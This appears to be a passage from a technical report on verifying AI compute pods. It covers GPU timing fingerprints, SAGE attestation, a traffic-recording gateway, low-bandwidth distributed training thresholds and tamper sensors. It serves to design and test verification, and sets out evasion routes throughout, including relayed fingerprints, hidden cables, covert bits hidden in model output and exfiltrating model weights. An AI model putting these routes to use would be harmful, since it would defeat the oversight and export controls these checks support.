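An owner who copies a chip's private key can sign whatever report the verifier expects, so researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on a key. One approach is to time a chip on a set task, since manufacturing leaves small differences even between chips of the same model. Another is to record the traffic on a data centre's outside cables. Researchers have run the timing methods on real GPUs, but never across the links of a pod. The traffic method exists as a design and a slow software simulation.

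### Timing a chip's memory

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that cloud customers can run to check which GPU they have rented. A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and an SM's position on the chip affects how quickly it can reach each part of the memory. The program makes one SM at a time read from one region of memory and counts the clock cycles until the data arrives, producing a grid of delays with one entry for each pair of SM and region. It then hashes a summary of the grid, together with the program's code and settings, into a certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU. "Topology" here means the layout inside a chip, not the cables between chips.

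The tests covered five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. On the RTX 5090, the grid was very stable during six hours at full load. The program took 358 snapshots, and an SM's delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles. Every snapshot had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. But this was one card in one session, at a median temperature of 62°C, so the result is only weak evidence that the grid would stay the same after a restart, a move to another rack or a year of wear.

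Alpay and Alpay's 100 percent identification score doesn't show that timing can distinguish two cards of the same model, because they tested an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They took the delay patterns of all 358 SMs (170 in the RTX 5090 and 188 in the RTX PRO 6000), removed overall differences in speed, and paired each pattern with the most similar one among the rest. Both patterns in every pair came from the same card, but a verifier could distinguish these two products by counting their SMs. For two cards of the same model, they rely on earlier research.

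The grid is better evidence about which product is in a slot. The V100's memory behaves as a single unit. The H200's memory has two halves, each closer to 66 of the SMs, and the B200 is made of two pieces of silicon with 74 SMs each. On the B200, reading from the far piece takes 308 cycles instead of 278. So an H200 in a slot meant for a B200 would produce the wrong pattern.

Alpay and Alpay also estimated where the machines were by measuring how long signals took to reach them from computers at known locations. Using 168 such computers, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. This is accurate enough to confirm which city a pod is in.

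### Telling apart two chips of the same model

A pod's owner who swaps out an H200 would probably replace it with another H200. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested whether a program can detect such a swap. In the program, one thread on each SM races to add one to a shared counter and records the number it finds there. The recorded numbers show the order in which the SMs reached the counter, and this order differs between GPUs. The program repeats the race many times to build a fingerprint.

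The verifier also supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the fingerprints. Each later check would use a different one of these seeds, so the owner couldn't reuse an old fingerprint.

Alpay and Alpay's grid lacks this protection, because it is supposed to look the same every time. An owner could record the grid of a genuine GPU and submit the recording after removing the GPU. This matters less to a cloud customer who runs the program personally, but in a pod the owner would run it.

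Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds. This gave 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5 percent). Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 percent).

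A verifier that identifies each chip with 98.8 percent accuracy would identify all 72 chips in a pod correctly in only about 42 percent of checks. Repeating the runs would help, though the interval for paired runs still allows for about one mistake per 72 chips.

The test also always chose the closest of the 24 registered GPUs, but a substitute in a pod might not be registered. The verifier would have to reject any fingerprint beyond a maximum distance from the registered one. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a strict maximum would reject some genuine chips, while a loose one might accept some substitutes. They don't give error rates for such a check, and they haven't yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes in temperature.

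If the method proves reliable, it would help most against copied keys. In the 12-device example, a device with a copy of GPU 5's key passed every part of the acceptance rule. It would fail a fingerprint check, because its chip has different manufacturing variations from GPU 5's. The owner could still pass the check by keeping the real GPU 5 running elsewhere and forwarding each seed to it. But attacks that open a chip to read its key may destroy the chip, leaving the owner with no GPU to forward the seeds to.

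A fingerprint that takes 2.9 seconds can't rule out forwarding by itself. If the owner made the program run 1 percent faster, that would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel about 2,900 kilometres and back.

### Timing the code instead of the chip

SAGE is an earlier system that uses timing to check what a GPU is running. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, built it for Nvidia's A100 because that GPU had no suitable hardware for attestation. The verifier runs on the server's main processor, inside an SGX enclave, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. A check works like this:

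1. The verifier loads a program onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
2. The program computes a checksum of its own code. The result depends on the challenges, and the calculation uses as much of the GPU as possible.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum, then compares both the answer and the time the GPU took.

If an attacker changes the program, the checksum changes. The attacker can add instructions that fake the correct checksum, but these take extra time. In the main test, the unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction that did nothing, the program took at least 0.4966 seconds. The system could therefore detect one extra instruction, but by a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds.

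About 0.5 percent of honest runs exceed the limit, which causes the verifier to repeat the check. In a pod of 72 GPUs, about 30 percent of rounds would include at least one false alarm.

The version in this test lacked one of SAGE's defences. An attacker can keep a clean copy of the program in memory, compute the checksum from that copy and run an altered program. To prevent this, the full design makes the program modify its own code as it runs. This version used only 75 percent of the GPU's capacity, which left room for an attacker's instructions. Another version restored full use of the GPU, but the verifier needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, depending on the processor. Ivanov and colleagues considered that too slow to be practical, but they believe Nvidia could do better with its knowledge of the hardware.

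SAGE would not detect a swapped chip if the replacement were another A100, because every A100 should give the same answer in the same time. A hidden GPU of a faster model could also answer on behalf of one running altered code. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues have the verifier take control of the GPUs in order, from fastest to slowest, but that works only for GPUs the verifier knows about.

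A GPU in a nearby room could also give the answers, because the time limit is 2.3 milliseconds above the average and a message can cross a data centre and return in much less than that. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adjusting the length of the calculation until the allowance is shorter than the network delay, but this would be hard within one building. They also exclude physical attacks on the GPU chip and on the processor that runs the verifier, and a pod's owner could attempt either.

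### Whether timing could reveal an added link

Neither fingerprinting study timed a connection between two GPUs. Alpay and Alpay measured delays between parts of the same chip, and those delays barely changed under heavy load. There is no reason to expect them to change when someone plugs in a cable.

A verifier could try timing the links. One extra metre of cable adds about 10 nanoseconds to a round trip, or about 20 clock cycles on the B200. This would be easy to detect if the delay between GPUs were as steady as the delay within a chip, but switches and encryption add delays too, and the test would work only if these were very consistent. It could reveal that someone had lengthened or rerouted an existing link, but it would miss a new cable in a spare port, because that would leave the existing links unchanged.

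A new link to an extra chip might slow other traffic enough to be detected. Alpay and Alpay note that programs sharing a GPU disturb each other's timing, and GPUs that share a switch might do the same. But the owner could disconnect the extra chip during a check.

### Recording all outside traffic

Timing tests don't show what data leaves a pod. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording all traffic into and out of a data centre in a form that the owner can't change later and the verifier can't read. The work first appeared as an Oxford research paper in April 2026, and a nearly identical version for the International Conference on Machine Learning followed in June. The most useful addition in the June version is a calculation of how many records a verifier has to check.

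The design relies on a gateway device at the edge of the data centre. For outgoing data, it would work as follows:

1. Inspectors make sure that every cable out of the data centre passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the owner could use to hide a message, such as port numbers. The replacement values are random, and both sides help to generate them. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
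3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, so that the owner can't signal through the gaps between them.
4. It hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, through a separate fibre.
5. The owner stores the complete data for as long as the agreement requires.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data, along with the prompts that produced it, to a secure facility. The facility runs the model again and checks that the output gives the same hash.

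The owner can't wait for a challenge and then invent harmless data, because finding different data with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

The verifier and the owner don't have to trust the same processor. A passive fibre splitter, which divides the light in a cable without electronics, gives each side its own copy of a signal. The owner can use its copy to confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can check that the owner hasn't tampered with them. This would suit an agreement between governments, since neither would want to rely on a chip the other had made.

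The verifier can detect false records by challenging a small random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *k* records at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 challenges, it has a 96 percent chance of detecting an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, regardless of the amount of traffic.

A dishonest verifier could try to guess the text behind a hash by hashing many likely phrases. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could find any meaningful sequence shorter than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

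### Costs and what exists

For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the owner would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of output a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. At the same rate, a pod of 72 GPUs would need about 0.9 petabytes a year, or 33 drives for around €16,500. Hashing is also cheap, since a programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13 percent of its circuits. These figures exclude the cost of the inspectors and of the facility that reruns the model.

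Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far they have a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly a two-hundredth of the Bureau of Industry and Security's example limit. Many of the parts have been in use for years. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses network taps to record the exact time of trades. But nobody has reported combining these parts into a working gateway and letting skilled attackers try to defeat it.

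The 2026 design builds on two proposals from 2025. Baker and colleagues at RAND described network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, as one layer of a verification system. Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "digital perimeter" that commits the owner to everything entering or leaving a cluster. A tap gives evidence about one cable, and a perimeter gives evidence about the whole cluster only if inspectors have found every cable. The gateway in the 2026 design also depends on inspectors finding every cable. The design's main advance is a detailed way for two sides that distrust each other to check the recording equipment.

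Scher and Thiergart's slow network switch is a simpler alternative that limits how much data leaves the pod but doesn't record what the data contains. A pod could use both, so that the switch slows any undeclared exchange and the gateway provides evidence of it.

### What the gateway would let through

Some hidden messages would still get out. Rounding differences can change the output slightly when a facility reruns a model, so the facility has to tolerate small mismatches. An owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The same method in a 72-GPU pod would carry only about 14 kilobits per second.

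Newer software can make a model's output exactly repeatable, which would close most of this gap. The owner could also fake a failed response and use the point where it stopped as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about 1 kilobit a day across the whole data centre.

The gateway does not restrict what information comes in, because users can send almost anything in a prompt. It also would not detect training that stays inside the data centre. If one gateway served a building with 50 pods, the owner could connect all 50 internally without sending any of the traffic between them through the gateway. Each fixed-set pod would therefore need its own gateway, or at least its own tap. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe taps for internal networks in later work.

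| Change to the pod | Timing fingerprint | SAGE | Gateway on the pod's outside cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU replaced with another product | Detected in tests | Should detect a slower GPU | Missed |
| GPU replaced with another of the same model | Worked among 24 registered H200s | Missed | Missed |
| Altered code on a GPU | Missed | Detected in tests on an A100 | Missed |
| Genuine GPU moved, with its answers relayed | Missed | Missed if the GPU is nearby | Missed if the relay uses a hidden cable |
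| Extra chip or link inside the pod | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gradients sent through a declared cable | Missed | Missed | Should detect, but untested |
| Hidden outside cable or radio | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of these methods would detect an extra internal link, so they can't replace switches and GPUs that authenticate every neighbour.

### How small a link matters

A verifier looking for hidden outside links has to know how small a link could still be useful. This depends on how much data two pods need to exchange to train one model.

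The 16-bit gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending them once over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. (The Bureau's example limit is 1 gigabyte per second, which is eight times faster.) If each step of ordinary training took 40 seconds to compute, the chips would spend about 97 percent of their time waiting for this exchange.

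In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") training, each group of chips trains alone for many steps and then shares the total change to its copy of the model. In an improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, groups can send different parts of the model at different times and keep computing while the data travels. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports that groups can also send four bits per parameter without making the model worse.

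Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went much further. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the ordinary internet, using up to 20 groups at a time, most with eight B200 GPUs. Each group trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, before exchanging updates. Out of every 4,096 changes, it sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest to add to later updates. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block of 4,096 parameters needed 896 bits instead of the 65,536 that 16-bit gradients would take. That is 73 times smaller. (Lidin and colleagues give a figure of 146 because they compare with 32-bit numbers.)

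For a 70-billion-parameter model, this compression reduces each exchange from 140 gigabytes to 1.9, so the 1-gigabit link could carry it in 15 seconds instead of 19 minutes. The table shows the average outgoing rate for one group, assuming every step takes 40 seconds, as it did for Covenant-72B.

| Training method | Data per exchange | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients at every step | 140 GB | 28 Gb/s |
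| 16-bit updates every 30 steps | 140 GB | 933 Mb/s |
| 4-bit updates every 30 steps | 35 GB | 233 Mb/s |
| Covenant-72B's compression every 30 steps | 1.9 GB | 13 Mb/s |

Covenant-72B achieved a total saving of about 2,200-fold, which is much of the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assumed. It is about 70 times larger than the models their evidence came from.

The finished model was also reasonably good for its size, scoring 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B used about 160 GPUs at a time, while Llama 3 used 16,384. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, but describes the trend as bad for any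 policy that depends on finding large clusters.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication averaged 70 seconds per round, assuming upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second. At that speed, uploading about 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes. A verifier should therefore base its threshold on the amount of data, which follows directly from the compression method.

### Even lower thresholds

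The average rate could be lower than 13 megabits per second. Exchanging updates every 50 steps would reduce it to 7.7, and every 100 steps to 3.8. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tested 50-step intervals on models with 512 million parameters, and groups that sent about 3 percent of their changes nearly matched ordinary training. However, Lidin and colleagues say that the 100-step interval in INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter project, reduced performance. An owner could also train more slowly, since halving the speed of the chips halves the average rate.

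Less efficient methods can still be worth using. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports low-bandwidth tests in which ordinary DiLoCo kept the chips busy 36 percent of the time at 100 megabits per second and 53 percent at 200. Ten pods at 36 percent do as much computation as 3.6 pods at full speed. That is a poor return for a company that pays for its own chips, but a government that wants one large model and can't get a large cluster might accept it.

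Groups that communicate this rarely can be far apart with little loss of training speed. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training across separate sites ran at about the same speed as training at one site, while the conventional method became more than 10 to 20 times slower. A pod could therefore be training with a hidden partner in another country.

These methods normally require each pod to hold a complete copy of the model, which limits the size of the model a small pod can help train. That limit may be weakening. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines low-communication training with compression of the data passed between parts of a single copy. Its estimates suggest that links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second could keep the chips busy more than 97 percent of the time. Its main results come from models with 512 million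 parameters, so it is weaker evidence than Covenant-72B.

### What a detector has to measure

An undeclared link that averages 13 megabits per second is very hard to detect from inside a pod. It carries 1.6 megabytes per second, about two millionths of the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can move over NVLink, so no plausible test for slower internal traffic would reveal it.

Spot checks would usually miss it too. On a 1-gigabit cable, the transfer takes 15 seconds out of every 20 minutes, so a check at a random moment has about a 1 in 80 chance of catching it. The owner could also skip an exchange when an inspector is due. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that DiLoCo-style methods still work when only some groups can share updates at a given time. A verifier needs ports that report every connection and count all the data they carry.

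The counter should record total volume as well as sudden peaks. An owner who spreads each update over the full 20 minutes, as *Streaming DiLoCo* makes possible, produces steady traffic with no obvious burst, but it still adds up to about 138 gigabytes a day. A total also covers data that travels without a network. If the servers had working USB ports, someone could carry a 1.9-gigabyte update on a memory stick between two pods in the same building every 20 minutes.

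The Bureau's limit of 1 gigabyte per second is about 600 times what Covenant-72B's method would need for a 70-billion-parameter model, so it would barely hinder an owner who used that method. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second is about 13 times too slow for the same method. At that speed, each exchange would take more than four hours, and pods that kept computing would complete about 380 steps between exchanges. This lower limit is a meaningful barrier today, but better compression or training methods could make up the 13-fold shortfall.

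A limit this tight must also leave enough bandwidth for honest use. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second and four bytes per token, a 72-GPU pod produces 4.6 megabits of text per second. This is above Scher and Thiergart's limit, which they based on a larger and slower model, but only about a third of the rate the hidden training would need. A limit of 5 megabits per second would therefore allow the text while slowing the exchange of updates.

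The format of the text matters more than its length. Chatbot services often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of labels and punctuation. In this format, the same pod would produce 230 megabits per second. A limit high enough to allow that would also allow 18 times the traffic that hidden training needs. The pod should send plain tokens, and a server outside it should add the formatting.

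If the owner sent updates through a declared cable, the gateway would have a good chance of finding them. Even in the wasteful format, updates at 13 megabits per second would make up about 5 percent of the pod's outgoing data. If they also made up 5 percent of the records, 100 random challenges would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one record containing update data, and the owner would have no prompt that reproduced it. Hiding the updates in the model's choice of words would be too slow, because a single update would take 12 days at 14 kilobits per second.

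An owner would do better to use a hidden cable or radio link, because neither the gateway nor a limit on the declared ports would detect it. The verifier would then have to rely on shielding, inspections and evidence that nobody had opened the hardware to install one.

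## Laboratory tests of sensors that detect physical tampering

An owner who extracts the private key from GPU 5 can pass the 12-device acceptance rule with a different chip in GPU 5's place. An owner who opens the rack can connect a hidden cable without extracting any key. A pod therefore needs physical protection for both its keys and its wiring. Researchers have tested several kinds of sensor that could help, but mostly on objects much smaller than a pod.

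### What key extraction does to GPU attestation

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access can extract attestation keys from current server processors. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia can no longer be trusted after such an attack.

In a Hopper server, each GPU signs its report with its own key, which the processor doesn't hold. But the processor signs the report on the confidential virtual machine that counts the devices, runs the driver and requests the evidence. An owner who had the processor's key could sign a valid report for a virtual machine that runs altered software and forwards reports from GPUs in another server. A cloud customer who relies on the combined result would then learn very little about the machine holding their data. A regulator who checks the 12 device signatures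 against a list would be less affected, because those signatures don't depend on the processor. SAGE, the timing test for GPU code, would no longer have a trustworthy verifier, because its verifier runs inside Intel's SGX.

The GPU's key may be harder to reach, but Nvidia's threat model excludes an owner who opens the chip's package, so something else has to detect the opening.

### Conductive meshes

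The oldest of these sensors is a mesh of thin conductive traces that covers the inside of an enclosure. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. A drill that breaks a trace or connects two separate traces changes the measurement and sets off an alarm. *Security system for detecting tampering and thermal side channel attacks* describes a mesh with three conductive layers that also detects changes in temperature.

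Another way to monitor a mesh is to send a short electrical pulse down a trace and time the echo from any damage. *Low-Cost Time-Domain Reflectometry System for Tamper-Sensing Mesh Monitoring* presents a circuit that does this with about €10 of parts and a resolution of a few hundred picoseconds. A pulse on a circuit board travels roughly 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so 300 picoseconds corresponds to about 2 centimetres of trace, allowing for the return trip.

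Manufacturers have long used meshes in commercial hardware security modules, which are small computers that store keys for banks, cloud companies and others. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140, has four levels, and from level 3 upwards a module must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares two examples. Amazon's module for its key management service has level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case and a switch that detects when someone removes the cover. IBM's 4767, a card that plugs into a server, has level 4 certification and uses a mesh along with voltage and temperature sensors.

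Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM module. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, and the certificate doesn't give the probability that a module will miss an attack, so a regulator who wanted error rates would have to ask the manufacturers for them or commission its own tests.

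### An envelope that produces its own key

An ordinary mesh needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disconnect the power before drilling. In *B-TREPID* (2018), Immler, Obermaier and colleagues built an envelope that needs no battery. Immler later contributed to the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues.

The envelope contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give every envelope a slightly different pattern of capacitances, and the device inside uses this pattern in place of a stored key:

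1. When the device starts, a circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the capacitances between the electrodes.
3. It derives a cryptographic key from them.
4. It uses the key to decrypt and authenticate the device's firmware.

When the power is off, the device holds no key for an attacker to steal. In a demonstration, when the team drilled into an envelope with a 0.3-millimetre drill, the capacitances changed and the data inside became unreadable.

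Immler and colleagues made and measured a set of envelopes, but a demonstration with a drill doesn't show how often the envelopes would miss attacks or raise false alarms. Those rates depend partly on how much the device corrects for small changes in capacitance caused by temperature and age. The device needs this correction to get the same key each time. Too little could make the key unavailable on a hot day, while too much could hide the effect of a small hole.

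Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving a key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so they suggest adding active sensors that respond in milliseconds. They also warn that encrypting the firmware doesn't permanently disable a stolen chip, because one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could unlock every chip of that type. This is less of a problem for attestation, because if the envelope's key also protects the key that signs reports, a damaged envelope prevents the device from signing even if the firmware has leaked.

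### Listening to the inside of a server

Staat and colleagues tested a method that can cover a whole server. They put two antennas in a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves reflect off everything inside, so a new object changes the received signal. The system records a reference signal while the case is intact and raises an alarm if a later measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold.

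To simulate attacks, a robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres deep. The more realistic test ran for ten days on a working Dell server whose processors alternated between idling and full load. The robot inserted a 1-millimetre needle to a depth of 40 millimetres at 117 positions. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of them, and a pair of radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

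These results are good for the parts of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 positions, but Staat and colleagues left out 53, nearly all of them in an area with poor coverage. The method is also weak near the walls of the case and probably under the motherboard. More antennas might fill some of these gaps.

The test had no false alarms only because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold afterwards to exclude them. Even with a threshold chosen in advance, ten days would be too short to show that false alarms are rare. If a system has no false alarms in a period *T*, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*T*. For ten days, that is 0.3 a day, or 110 a year. To show that a server has at most one false alarm every ten years, researchers would need 30 server-years without a false alarm, for example by running 30 servers for a year.

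Staat and colleagues also kept the measuring equipment outside the server and used only metal needles. They didn't test the system against an attacker who knew how it worked, and they suggest that an independent team try to break a finished version.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) examines two practical problems with the original system. It used 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which could conflict with regulations, and moving fans disturbed its measurements. The researchers added a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can switch to change the paths of the radio waves. They then inserted a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres deep at 250 positions in a desktop computer, measuring with only 20 megahertz of spectrum.

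| Reflector settings | Fan | Threshold set with fan | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | Off | Off | 0% | 25% |
| Tuned | On | Off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random reflector settings, switching on one fan made the sensor either raise an alarm most of the time or, with a higher threshold, miss most of the needles. Tuning the reflectors while the fan was running removed most of the fan's effect.

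The false-alarm percentages are for single measurements. At a rate of 2.4 percent (6 out of 250), a sensor that took one measurement a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day. If the target were at most one false alarm per decade, a sensor that took one measurement a second could raise only one in about 315 million measurements, and a test with 250 measurements cannot show that a sensor is this reliable.

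The panel also protects against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the effect of tampering. Producing the right signal is much harder when the panel's settings change at random and the attacker doesn't know them. In the most favourable frequency ranges, the system missed fewer than 10 percent of needles under this attack.

### Measuring the power supply from inside a chip

Radio monitoring needs a closed metal case. Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, tried to detect tampering from inside the chip that needs protection. A chip receives power through a network of wires, capacitors and solder joints. The network's impedance, or opposition to a changing current, depends on all these parts. A circuit on the chip draws a current that rises and falls at frequency *f*, measures the resulting variation in voltage and calculates

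|*Z*(*f*)| = |*V*(*f*)| / |*I*(*f*)|.

Repeating this at many frequencies gives an impedance profile, which the chip compares with one stored when the board was new.

The researchers tested the method on commercial development boards with FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. It detected when they added or removed components, attached wires or probes to the board, held an electromagnetic probe near the chip without touching it, or slightly polished the chip package. Removing a fan or heat sink also changes the impedance, which would be useful for GPUs because an attacker usually has to remove the cooler to reach the chip.

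Mosavirik and colleagues call their work "only the first steps" and don't claim the method is error-free. The method works only while the chip has power, so it can't erase a key during an attack on a pod that is switched off, but it could compare profiles the next time the chip starts.

An FPGA can run the sensor as an added program, but other chips would need new circuits for it. Measurements on a GPU would also be noisier, because a GPU such as the B200 can draw up to 1,200 watts and its power use changes with its workload. Measuring before the workload starts would avoid some of this noise.

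*ChipletQuake* (2025) applies impedance sensing to packages with several pieces of silicon, where an attacker might replace one piece or probe the wires between them. These packages are closer to modern AI chips such as the B200, which has two pieces.

*SoK*, a review of research on circuit-board security by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, criticises recent papers for rarely discussing implementation errors or the security of the whole system. This matters for pods because even a sensor that detects every probe is useless if the owner can change its stored reference or disconnect it from the component that erases the key.

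### From a security card to a rack

At least one company, the start-up TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI chips. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), the gateway paper by Cankaya and colleagues, cites TamperSec's website (Happel, 2026) on protecting AI hardware from tampering. This reference is not evidence of how well the enclosures work.

Private Machines already sells a fully protected server, the ENFORCER SRX1. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes it as the first cloud-ready server with FIPS 140-2 level 4 certification. A fully protected enclosure can therefore be larger than a card, but a pod is much larger than a server and produces far more heat.

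A PCIe slot supplies a security card with at most 75 watts. Seventy-two GPUs at 1,200 watts each produce 86 kilowatts of heat, more than 1,100 times as much. Fans would have to move about 4.8 cubic metres of air a second to remove this heat if the air warmed by 15°C. At an air speed of 5 metres per second, that requires almost a square metre of openings on each side of the enclosure. Water that warms by 10°C could remove the same heat at about 2 litres a second, through a pipe less than 4 centimetres wide.

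Liquid cooling makes a pod much easier to seal. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a similar barrier in the pipes, or a closed loop of coolant that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe goes through the enclosure.

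Cables are less of a problem for a fixed-set pod than for an ordinary rack. A rack built to join a large cluster has many fast network cables, and each one needs an opening in the enclosure. The limit on a sealed pod's communication allows a simpler enclosure, with openings only for power, cooling and perhaps one slow network connection.

Vibration and temperature changes would probably cause more trouble. A single fan disturbed the radio sensor in a desktop computer, and a rack can have dozens of fans as well as pumps. The processor temperature in Staat and colleagues' server varied by more than 20°C, but they warn that shipping could expose equipment to a wider temperature range, as well as humidity and shocks. If a factory set the alarm threshold in a quiet room, the pod might raise a false alarm as soon as its owner switched it on.

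A larger mesh is also harder to maintain. A rack 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall has an outer surface of nearly 9 square metres. With traces 1 millimetre apart, a mesh over that surface would need almost 9 kilometres of trace, and a break anywhere along it would trigger an alarm.

Staat and colleagues say that a radio system must treat even a temporary loss of power as a breach, because someone could have tampered with it while it was off. A pod that spends six weeks on a ship would therefore need a battery that lasts at least that long. The manufacturer could instead ship the pod without an active signing key and have an inspector enrol it on arrival, but seals would then have to protect it on the way. The battery-free envelope avoids the problem of power loss, at least for parts small enough to fit inside one.

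### Chip, tray or rack

A manufacturer can put the protective boundary around each chip, each server tray or the whole rack. For a pod laid out like a GB200 NVL72 rack, with its 27 trays, the choices compare like this:

| Boundary | Enclosures | What stays exposed | What a repair opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each GPU | 72, plus the switches | All cables and circuit boards | Nothing, if technicians replace the sealed module |
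| Each tray | 27 | Cables between trays | One tray, usually with four GPUs |
| Whole rack | 1 | The outside connection | Everything |

A boundary around the chip is the best protection for a key. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with the circuits inside would require advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam. But the boundary would not stop an owner from connecting a cable to a spare port on another device. The data leaving each chip would also need encryption. A cover that sits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well.

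A rack enclosure protects the wiring as well as the chips. Signed reports and timing tests can miss an extra chip or cable inside a pod, but an owner would have to open the rack to install one. However, a single breach gives an attacker access to every chip. Petrie and Aarne add that a larger surface has more room for flaws, although larger enclosures would be quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip.

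Repairs make a sealed rack inconvenient. At the failure rates estimated earlier, a pod of 72 chips might need two to six replacements a year, and each repair would expose the other 71 chips. A mesh envelope also can't be resealed after someone opens it. Radio monitoring is easier to reset, because an inspector can close the case and record a new reference. During a repair, this could happen just before the issuer signs the new membership list.

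The strongest arrangement would combine a small sealed boundary around each chip's key with a radio sensor around the rack. An owner who defeated the rack's sensor could add a cable but would still lack a key for the extra chip. The arrangement protects best if the links are encrypted, because otherwise a chip without a key could use the cable.

### How an alarm becomes remote evidence

A sensor inside a pod can't simply send the verifier a warning, because the owner controls the network cable and could block the message. Key erasure, which the flexHEG design uses, solves this problem. In a pod, a controller inside the enclosure could handle it as follows:

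1. When an inspector seals the pod, the controller generates a private key and stores it in memory that needs constant power. The issuer adds the matching public key to the membership list.
2. The controller compares sensor readings with the reference.
3. If a reading exceeds the threshold, the controller erases the private key.
4. The verifier later sends a nonce. The controller can't sign it, so the pod fails attestation.

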